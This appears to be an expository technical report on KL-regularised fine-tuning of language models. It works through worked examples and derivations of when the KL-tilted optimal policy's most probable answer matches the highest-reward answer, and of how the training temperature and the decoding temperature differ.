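# KL-tilted policies and temperature-zero decoding: whether they favour the same answers, and when the difference matters in deployed models

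## What are a KL-tilted policy and a temperature-zero policy?

A large language model writes an answer piece by piece, normally drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes. After the first training on large amounts of text, developers usually train the model again to make answers that people prefer, or that pass some check, more probable. The most common form of this second training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. In theory, the exact solution is the earlier model's probabilities reweighted towards high-scoring answers. This solution is the KL-tilted policy, and it is still random, so mediocre answers keep some of their probability. A temperature-zero policy gives one top-ranked answer every time. Whether the two favour the same answer depends on how answers are ranked, which is easy to miss because "temperature" names two separate settings and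 "the best answer" can mean at least three things.

### Answers, policies and rewards

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build the list of tokens, repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example "abcababc". The most frequent pair is "ab", and replacing it with d gives "dcddc". Replacing "dc" with e then gives "ede". On real text, the same procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

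An answer $y$ is a finite sequence of tokens that ends with a stop marker. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt $x$ and on the tokens so far, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that the token-by-token probabilities and the whole-answer probabilities determine each other. Either set therefore describes the model completely.

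A policy assigns a probability to every possible answer for each prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores. In the textbook version, an agent takes a long chain of actions, but language-model training usually treats the complete answer as one action with one score (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This simplification shortens the mathematics below. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single answer for each prompt.

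The reference policy, $\pi_0$, is the model before reward training. It has usually already learned the question-and-answer format by imitating example answers. Its support is the set of answers to which it gives non-zero probability.

The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer. For a mathematics problem a program can check the result and return 1 or 0. For most other requests the score comes from a reward model, a neural network that developers fit to human comparisons between pairs of answers. The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

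$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards split the votes evenly, an answer whose reward is 1 higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded human choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons can't determine the zero point of the scale. This is harmless because adding the same constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It also doesn't change which answer scores highest.

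The last ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

From here on, the formulas leave out the prompt. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It isn't symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one. With the new policy as the first argument, as here, the divergence is large when the new policy often gives answers that are rare under the reference, and infinite if it ever gives answers outside the reference's support. A policy that always gives one answer $y$ has a divergence of $-\log \pi_0(y)$, which is about 14 if the reference produces that answer once in a million draws.

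### The objective and its solution

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

that is, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference. The number $\beta$, which is always positive here, is the training temperature. A large $\beta$ holds the policy close to $\pi_0$; a small one leaves more room to chase reward.

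The main reason for the penalty is that a reward model only approximates what people want, and is accurate mainly on answers like those it was fitted to. On very different answers, a high score is a poor guide to quality. Lambert reports that over-optimised models have produced repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong results. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. Most implementations still use it as of 2026. However, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites recent work on automatically checked rewards that recommends dropping the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The formula below is not the target for a model trained without the penalty.

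With the penalty in place, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^{\ast}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's reference probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and dividing by $Z$ makes the results add up to 1. The proof takes a few lines. Start from the divergence between an arbitrary policy $\pi$ and the candidate $\pi^{\ast}$, and substitute the formula for $\pi^{\ast}$:

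$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\ast}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] + \log Z.$$

The first term on the right is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, so the first two terms together equal $-J(\pi)/\beta$. Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\ast}).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. The other term is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi = \pi^{\ast}$. So $\pi^{\ast}$ is the unique maximiser, and the objective's maximum value is $\beta \log Z$. This argument requires $Z$ to be finite, which is guaranteed if the reward has an upper limit.

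The result is much older than chatbots. In physics, $\pi^{\ast}$ is a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, and in reinforcement learning it is called a softmax or Boltzmann policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory in the 2000s and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

If two answers' rewards differ by 1, the tilted policy multiplies the reference policy's odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The strength of the tilt is therefore hard to judge from $\beta$ without knowing the scale of the rewards.

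If $\pi_0(y)$ is zero, so is $\pi^{\ast}(y)$. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that when all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the tilt raises or lowers an answer's probability by at most a factor of $e^{2B/\beta}$. Every answer that was possible before training therefore remains possible afterwards, as long as $\beta$ is above zero.

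### Two temperatures

The decoding temperature, $T$, enters only when a finished model generates text. For each candidate token $v$ the network computes a raw score $z_v$, and generation software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula that *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ these are the probabilities the model learned. A lower value sharpens them and a higher value flattens them. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Dividing by zero is impossible, so in practice "$T = 0$" means greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling.

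Both are called temperatures because each divides a quantity inside an exponential. The training temperature $\beta$ scales the rewards of complete answers, and its effect is stored in the model's weights. The decoding temperature $T$ acts on one token at a time and doesn't use rewards. A developer can train at a moderate $\beta$ and a user can then decode at $T = 0$, or the reverse.

In this report, a small $\beta$ always means a strong pull towards reward. Other papers use different notation. Kang writes $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses $\beta$ in the opposite sense, so that a large $\beta$ means a strong pull.

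### Three things that go by "the argmax"

The argmax of a quantity is the option for which that quantity is largest. A model's "top answer" can mean the argmax of any of three quantities.

- The highest-reward answer maximises $r(y)$ over the support. If several answers tie, they form the reward argmax set. The reference policy matters here only by deciding which answers are in the running.
- The mode of the tilted policy is the complete answer with the largest $\pi^{\ast}(y)$, or equivalently the largest $\log \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$. Reward counts, and so does how common the answer was before training.
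- The greedy output is what comes out when the trained model takes its most probable token at every step. No step of this procedure compares complete answers, so the output need not be the trained model's own mode.

The formula that turns scores into token probabilities never returns exactly zero, so the support of an ordinary language model contains essentially every string of tokens. The string with the highest learned reward may be one that the model would not produce in a billion attempts. Since nobody can search the whole set, in practice people use best-of-N, where they draw N answers from the model, score them all, and keep the one with the highest reward.

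Kang and a companion paper, Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, sharpened the question of how these notions relate, because both judge alignment training only by the answer that the learned reward ranks first. The measure bears the name "temperature-zero regret", but the rule behind it picks the highest-reward answer and is not greedy decoding. (The "greedy" in the first paper's title is a further trap. It refers to training on the current reward estimate without deliberate exploration, and the policy in question still answers at random.)

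### Trained models only approximate the tilted policy

Nobody computes $\pi^{\ast}$ directly. The sum $Z$ runs over every possible answer, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive. The traditional route is to adjust the network's weights with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which samples answers, scores them and makes many small updates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of the penalised objective among others. The method of Rafailov and colleagues, DPO (direct preference optimization), takes a shortcut by solving the tilt formula for the reward:

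$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\ast}(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the awkward $Z$ cancels when we substitute this expression for the reward, and training becomes a classification problem on pairs of answers. This leads to the same kind of tilted policy if optimisation is perfect and the model is flexible enough, but real training meets neither condition.

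A network with a fixed architecture can represent only some distributions, and usually the exact tilt isn't among them. Dymetman uses the identity from the proof to show that the best policy the network can represent is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\ast})$. This policy is closest to the tilted policy in that sense, but it may not have the same most probable answer.

Commercial models are further still from the formula. As of 2026, according to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and some published recipes from other developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Probably no single $\pi_0$, $r$ and $\beta$ describe the result. The tilted policy is best treated as the target of one training stage. Claims about it apply to a deployed model only to the extent that this stage dominates and comes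 close to its target.

### A running example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy strongly favours A, which has the lowest reward, and rarely gives C, which has the highest. At $\beta = 1$, each answer's weight is its reference probability times $e^{r}$, and the weights add up to $Z \approx 1.749$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Tilted probability |
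|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.389 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.211 |

The tilt has more than quadrupled the probability of C and greatly reduced the probability of A. Although A has the lowest reward, it is still the most probable answer, about one percentage point ahead of B.

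## When is the highest-reward answer also the tilted policy's most probable answer?

At β = 1 in the running example, C has the highest reward but A is the most probable answer. A small enough β would make C the most probable. How small β has to be depends on how far C's reward exceeds the others' and how much more probable the others were before training.

### The condition

The normalising sum $Z$ cancels when one divides the tilted probabilities of two answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result as

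$$\log\frac{\pi^{\ast}(y_1)}{\pi^{\ast}(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Let $y^+$ be an answer with the highest reward. It is a mode of the tilted policy exactly when no rival is more probable, which means that the right-hand side must be at least zero against every rival $y$. Rearranging gives the agreement condition:

$$r(y^+) - r(y) \;\ge\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y^+)} \quad \text{for every } y \text{ in the support.}$$

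The left side is the reward advantage of $y^+$ over the rival, which is never negative. The right side is β times the rival's advantage in log-probability under the reference policy. If the rival is no more probable than $y^+$ under that policy, the right side is at most zero and the inequality holds. Only answers that the reference policy produces more often than $y^+$ can therefore keep $y^+$ from being a mode.

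An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps to explain where the head start comes from. Write $H(\pi)$ for the entropy of a policy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Then $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_0(y)]$, and the training objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(y) + \beta\log\pi_0(y)\big] + \beta H(\pi).$$

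The entropy term is larger when probability is spread more evenly, but it doesn't depend on which answers get the most probability. Only the first term depends on this, because it adds $\beta\log\pi_0(y)$ to each answer's reward. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so this adjustment lowers the reward, and it does so more for rare answers. The tilted policy's most probable answer is the one with the highest adjusted reward.

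If the reference is uniform on its support, every answer has the same deduction, so the tilted policy's modes are the highest-reward answers for every β. *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that this special case is known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. It includes Kang's simulation, where the reference is uniform over six actions. The tilted policy's mode there is the action with the highest learned reward at any training temperature, so the simulation could not have shown a disagreement between them. With a non-uniform reference, the mode and the highest-reward answer agree only if every reward gap is at least β times the corresponding log-ratio.

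The condition also limits how much reward is lost when the mode is some other answer $\hat y$. In that case, $\hat y$ must have been more probable than $y^+$ before training, and its reward is at most $\beta\log(\pi_0(\hat y)/\pi_0(y^+))$ below the maximum. In the running example at β = 1, this limit is log 14 ≈ 2.64, and the actual shortfall is 2.

### The threshold for β

If the higher-reward answer in a pair is less probable under the reference policy, the tilted policy makes the two equally probable at a single value of β, which is the reward gap divided by the log-ratio of their reference probabilities. The running example has three such pairs.

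- B overtakes A when β falls below 1/log(0.70/0.25) ≈ 0.971.
- C overtakes A when β falls below 2/log(0.70/0.05) ≈ 0.758.
- C overtakes B when β falls below 1/log(0.25/0.05) ≈ 0.621.

The mode is therefore A for β above 0.971, B between 0.621 and 0.971, and C below 0.621. The crossing of A and C at 0.758 does not affect the mode, because B is more probable than both there.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mode |
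|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.561 | 0.330 | 0.109 | A |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.321 | 0.400 | 0.279 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.268 | 0.399 | 0.333 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | C |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | C |

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this kind of prediction by training a small policy on a toy problem with two high-reward answers. One had reward 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference, and the other had reward 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. By the formula, the second answer should become more probable than the first when β falls below 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and in the trained policy this change did occur between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

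For a whole set of answers, let $m$ be the reference probability of the most common top-reward answer, and $r_{\max}$ its reward. The threshold is the smallest of the pairwise values:

$$\beta^{\ast} = \min_{y}\; \frac{r_{\max}-r(y)}{\log\big(\pi_0(y)/m\big)},$$

where the minimum runs over the lower-reward answers with $\pi_0(y) > m$. Below $\beta^{\ast}$ every mode is a top-reward answer, and above it none is. If no lower-reward answer is more common than $m$, there is no threshold and the two notions agree for every β.

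On a finite set with at least one such rival, $\beta^{\ast}$ is positive. It is also positive on an infinite set if some answer attains the highest reward. Probabilities sum to 1, so fewer than $1/m$ answers can each have a probability above $m$, and the minimum is still over a finite list. However, $m$ may be extremely small. A cautious bound that requires no knowledge of the rivals is $\beta^{\ast} \ge \Delta/\log(1/m)$, where Δ is the gap between the highest reward and the next highest. With a gap of 1 and a best answer that the reference produces once in a million draws, the highest-reward answer is also the tilted policy's most probable answer for any β below about 0.072. If the best answer instead has a log-probability of −200, which is ordinary for a few paragraphs of text, the same gap guarantees this only for β below 0.005.

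Repeated training can cross the threshold without any change in β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that when each round of training uses the previous round's result as its reference, the tilts multiply, so $k$ rounds at β have the same ideal solution as one round at β/k. In the running example, A is still the most probable answer after one round at β = 1, but a second round lowers the effective β to 0.5 and makes C the most probable. The equivalence applies only to ideal solutions. In the paper's experiments, it appeared in the reward model's scores, but resetting the reference gave significantly higher true reward than lowering β.

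The threshold also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a penalty with the arguments swapped, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which some popular algorithms may estimate by accident. Each answer then has probability $\beta\,\pi_0(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the running example at β = 1, Λ is about 2.113, and A, B and C get probabilities of about 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. The most probable answer is C, whereas under the usual penalty it is A. So the rewards, the reference and β aren't enough to determine the most probable answer without the direction of the KL penalty.

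### Ties

When two answers have the same reward, the reward term in the log-ratio formula vanishes, so their relative probability under the tilted policy is the same as under the reference, regardless of β. Below the threshold, the modes are therefore the top-reward answers that are most probable under the reference. They include every top-reward answer only if the reference gives all of them the same probability.

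In a five-answer example from Dymetman's paper on binary rewards, three answers are correct, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two are wrong, with 0.25 each. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the three correct answers tie for the highest reward. But for every β below about 7.8, the tilted policy has a single most probable answer, the correct one with reference probability 0.22. However small β becomes, the three correct answers keep the same shares of their combined probability: 20%, 44% and 36%.

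Even when reward completely outweighs the reference, there can be a harmless difference between the two descriptions, because several answers may tie for the highest reward and the most probable answer is one of them. Kang's main theorems rule out ties by assuming that each prompt has a unique best answer, ahead of the rest by some minimum margin. This assumption is reasonable for fine-grained reward models but excludes a checker that accepts several answers.

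A developer who wants all good answers to be modes can change the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues choose as an anchor $z$ the good answer that is most common under the reference, and then replace the reward of every good answer $y$ by

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_0(z) - \log\pi_0(y)\big).$$

The added term cancels the hidden deduction, so all good answers become equally probable. In Dymetman's example at β = 1, the three correct answers would get rewards of about 1.79, 1 and 1.20. Their tilted probabilities would change from 0.146, 0.322 and 0.263 under the plain reward to 0.261 each. The same authors propose this change to remedy the loss of variety after training.

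### Rewards of 0 and 1

A right-or-wrong checker gives every correct answer a reward 1 higher than every wrong answer. The tilted policy's most probable answer is therefore wrong exactly when, under the reference policy, the most likely wrong answer is more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the most likely correct one. At β = 0.5, this factor is about 7.4.

According to Dymetman's formulas for this case, the tilt also multiplies the odds of producing a correct answer by this same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% means raising the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.23. Even then, a wrong answer is still the mode if it started out more than 81 times as likely as any single correct one. If the reference is already right half the time, reaching 90% takes a factor of only 9 (β ≈ 0.455), and the threshold for a wrong answer to remain the mode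 falls to 9 times as well.

Head starts of this size are easy to imagine, because there are often many ways to write a correct solution. For example, a reference might give one particular wrong answer 30% of the time and otherwise give one of a thousand equally likely correct answers, each with a probability of 0.07%. At β = 1 the tilted policy is correct about 86% of the time, but its mode is the wrong answer, at about 14%, because each correct answer has a probability below 0.1%. A random draw from this policy is therefore far better than its most probable answer. The mode becomes correct only when β falls below about 0.165. The example is extreme because all the errors are word-for-word identical. If the errors were as varied as the correct solutions, the problem would mostly disappear.

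### Long answers

The agreement condition is much harder to meet for long answers, because a small disadvantage at each token adds up. In the usual set-up, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward model scores the answer once, at the end, while the KL penalty builds up token by token.

Suppose the highest-reward answer's log probability under the reference policy is on average 0.1 nats (natural-log units) lower per token than that of a rival of the same length. That is a difference in probability of about 10% per token, but over 200 tokens it adds up to 20 nats, which makes the rival about 485 million times as likely under the reference. At β = 0.1, the highest-reward answer needs a reward advantage of 20 × 0.1 = 2 to be as probable as the rival under the tilted policy.

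How demanding is a gap of 2? Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, restate the log-ratio formula in terms of votes. If a fraction α of raters prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then

$$\frac{\pi^{\ast}(y_w)}{\pi^{\ast}(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

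A reward gap of 2 corresponds to 88% of raters preferring the higher-reward answer. An answer that 80% of raters prefer would therefore remain less probable than its rival in this example. But the outcome is very sensitive to β. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.02 is enough, which corresponds to a 50.5% majority. Whether length matters in a training run thus depends mostly on how large β is relative to the spread of rewards.

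Answers of unequal length are a harder case because each additional token lowers an answer's probability. If each token lowers the log-probability by 0.5 nats on average, a 200-token answer has a log-probability 75 nats lower than an equally fluent 50-token one. At β = 0.1, the longer answer needs a reward advantage of 7.5 to be as probable under the tilted policy, which means winning all but about one in 1,800 votes. Even a reference that draws each token uniformly from a 50,000-token vocabulary favours shorter answers, since each additional token lowers the log-probability by 10.8 nats.

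*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which studies training without known correct answers, gives a related result. Under its objective, a policy that departs systematically from the reference at a constant fraction of positions incurs a KL penalty that grows at least in proportion to length.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often the condition holds on real preference data. They took pairs of answers with recorded votes and computed how often a perfectly trained model would give the preferred answer the higher probability, over a range of values of β. For three of four openly available models (the 7-billion-parameter versions of Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Llama 2 Chat), the median was 99%, and the worst β gave 90% or 91%. For the fourth, Gemma 7B, the median was 93% and the worst β gave 67%. These figures compare only two answers at a time. Being the mode is a stricter requirement, since the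 highest-reward answer must be more probable than every other answer.

The actual models ranked only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly. When Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the answer's length, the figure rose to 53% or 54%, which suggests that length explains much of the failure. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, which are less probable. The correction is useful only for diagnosis, because nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities.

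Most of the remaining shortfall comes from training that stops well before the optimum. In a separate experiment, DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when validation loss reached its lowest point. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favours the worse answer by $c$ nats, the ranking flips only when the pair's DPO loss falls to $\log(1+e^{-\beta c})$. In the 20-nat example at β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 at the start of training to 0.127. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the exact percentages may not carry over to current ones. Still, the results are a reason to treat the threshold as optimistic, because the trained policy may disagree with the reward even when β is small enough for the ideal policy to agree with it.

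### Kang's invariance lemma

One result in this literature is easy to mistake for a proof that the two notions always agree. Kang's proofs use centred rewards: from each reward, subtract the average reward that the reference policy earns on the same prompt,

$$\bar r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y')].$$

Centring subtracts an amount that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. By Kang's lemma, this leaves the predicted human choices, the KL-tilted policy and the set of highest-reward answers unchanged. Centring is a case of the constant shift already discussed for the Bradley–Terry model. The tilted policy stays the same because subtracting a constant $c$ multiplies both $Z$ and every weight $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ by $e^{-c/\beta}$, so the factor cancels.

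In the companion paper on personalised alignment, Kang restates the lemma as the claim that centring doesn't change the "KL-tilted policies, or supportwise argmax sets". Each is the same before and after centring, but it doesn't follow that the tilted policy and the reward have the same argmax.

In the running example, the reference policy's average reward is 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35. Subtracting this average gives centred rewards of −0.35, 0.65 and 1.65, and the tilted probabilities at β = 1 are still 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. A is still the most probable answer, and C still has the highest reward. A shift that depends only on the prompt cannot change whether the two answers agree, because the agreement condition contains only differences between rewards.

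Multiplying the rewards, by contrast, can change the tilted policy's mode. Doubling them has the same effect on the policy as halving β, and at an effective β of 0.5 the mode moves from A to C. C remains the highest-reward answer, as it would under any increasing transformation. Because the mode can move while the highest-reward answer stays the same, the two are not always the same answer.

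## What happens as each of the two temperatures goes to zero?

In the running example, lowering the training temperature β to 0.5 makes C, the highest-reward answer, the most probable. If β stays at 1 and the decoding temperature T goes to zero, the policy always gives A, the lowest-reward answer. Both changes sharpen the policy, but only lowering β reliably shifts it towards higher-reward answers.

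The formulas below apply the temperature T to complete answers, by raising each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Real decoders apply it to one token at a time, which generally gives a different distribution.

### The two limits

Cooling the tilted policy in this way gives a family with two temperatures:

$$p_{\beta,T}(y) \;\propto\; \pi^{\ast}(y)^{1/T} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{1/T}\, e^{r(y)/(\beta T)}.$$

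At T = 1, the cooled distribution over whole answers is the tilted policy. The training temperature β affects only the reward factor, while T affects both. Halving T doubles the weight on reward, as halving β would, but it also squares the reference probabilities. Cooling whole answers therefore preserves their ranking by probability, so it can never change the mode.

- As β → 0 with T = 1, the policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the reward argmax set. To see this, divide every weight by $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$. Top-reward answers keep the weight $\pi_0(y)$, and the weight of every other answer shrinks to zero.
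- As T → 0 with β fixed, the policy approaches the mode of π\*. Dividing every weight by the largest one leaves the mode at 1 and every less probable answer at a number below 1, which vanishes when raised to a growing power. Exact ties share the probability equally.

In the running example at β = 1, the limits are C and A. The limits can differ even when β is low enough that the mode is a top-reward answer. In Dymetman's example with three correct answers, the β → 0 limit still gives all three, while the T → 0 limit always gives the most common one.

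With a uniform reference, only the product βT matters, so the two temperatures do the same thing.

Removing the KL penalty altogether is slightly different from taking β → 0. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy without a penalty puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers, which they call distribution collapse. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any split of the probability among them is equally good without a penalty. Taking β → 0 gives one particular split, in which the tied answers keep their proportions from the reference policy.

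### How small is small enough?

Let $p$ be the reference policy's total probability on the reward argmax set, and Δ the gap between the highest reward and the next highest. After the division by $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, the top-reward answers have a total weight of $p$, and all the others together have at most $(1-p)e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. Hence

$$\text{probability outside the argmax set} \;\le\; \frac{1-p}{p}\, e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

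For the running example, the bound on the probability of A or B is $19e^{-1/\beta}$. At β = 0.25, the bound is 0.35 and the actual probability is 0.088. At β = 0.1, the bound is about 0.0009 and the actual probability is 0.0002.

Solving for β shows that at most a fraction ε falls outside the set whenever

$$\beta \le \frac{\Delta}{\log\big((1-p)/(p\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

If the reference policy produces a top-reward answer once in a million draws and the gap between the highest and second-highest rewards is 1, β ≈ 0.054 is enough to put 99% of the probability on top-reward answers. The required β is proportional to the gap but depends only logarithmically on how rare top-reward answers are. A checker that returns 0 or 1 has a gap of 1, whereas a reward model with finely graded scores can give the top two answers nearly equal rewards, which requires a tiny β. With infinitely many answers,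 there may be no gap. The limit still holds if some answer attains the highest reward, but the bound no longer gives a rate of convergence.

As T → 0, sampling concentrates on the mode more slowly when the runner-up is nearly as probable. In the running example at β = 1, B is 97% as probable as A. B's probability is still 43% at T = 0.1 and falls to 5% at T = 0.01. A low decoding temperature can therefore leave a lot of randomness when two complete answers are nearly tied.

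### Expected reward on the way down

Both derivatives of expected reward come from one standard fact. If the probabilities are proportional to $a(y)e^{s f(y)}$, the average of any quantity changes with $s$ at a rate equal to its covariance with $f$. For the training temperature, $s = 1/\beta$ and $f = r$. For the decoding temperature, $s = 1/T$ and $f = \log\pi_0 + r/\beta$. This gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}(r) \quad (T=1), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial(1/T)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\beta} + \mathrm{Cov}(r, \log\pi_0),$$

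with the variance and covariance taken under the current distribution, including any cooling.

Lowering β never lowers expected reward, because the derivative of expected reward with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward, which is never negative. Dymetman derives the same result from the convexity of log Z as a function of 1/β. The slope of log Z is the expected reward, and the slope of a convex function never decreases.

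The covariance can be positive or negative. It is negative if high-reward answers tend to be rare under the reference, and it can then outweigh the variance term. At β = T = 1 in the running example, the variance is 0.576 and the covariance is −0.738, so lowering T initially reduces expected reward at a rate of 0.163 per unit of 1/T. The table starts from β = T = 1 and divides either β or T by the same factor, leaving the other at 1.

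| Temperature divided by | Probability of C, lower β | Expected reward, lower β | Probability of C, lower T | Expected reward, lower T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.211 | 0.811 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 1.385 | 0.125 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.912 | 1.908 | 0.039 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 2.000 | 0.001 | 0.428 |
| limit | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering T can also raise expected reward at first and then reduce it. At β = 0.7 the mode is B. Expected reward rises from 1.065 at T = 1 to 1.174 at T = 0.2, because cooling removes A before C. It then falls to 1 at T = 0, because cooling removes C too and leaves only B. So a developer who finds that T = 0.5 gives a higher expected reward than T = 1 can't conclude that T = 0 would be better still.

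*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves the covariance rule for any policy and any measure of quality. Under this rule, cooling raises quality at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and the policy's log-probability. The paper also shows that cooling is a KL tilt with the policy's log-probability as the reward. Cooling to T is equivalent to ideal KL-penalised training with that reward and a penalty weight of T/(1 − T), so T = 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 1. Cooling therefore has the same effect as training the model to favour answers to which it already gives high probability, which is useful only if those answers are good.

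Their experiments fit this account. They sampled approximately from the whole-answer distribution at T = 0.25, using a slow method that proposes changes to an answer and accepts or rejects them. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 50.8% to 71.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. For a network with random weights, the same procedure raised the log-probability of the answers, but accuracy stayed at zero. When they replaced correctness with artificial rewards, the gain from lowering the temperature grew roughly in proportion to the covariance.

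Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) show the contrast between the two temperatures most clearly in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. They trained three small models on mathematics with targets of the form $\pi_0^{\alpha}e^{r/\beta}$, which let them vary the sharpening of the starting model (α) separately from the weight on correct answers (1/β). Lowering β improved accuracy and stability across their tests. Extra sharpening helped only sometimes, and then only slightly.

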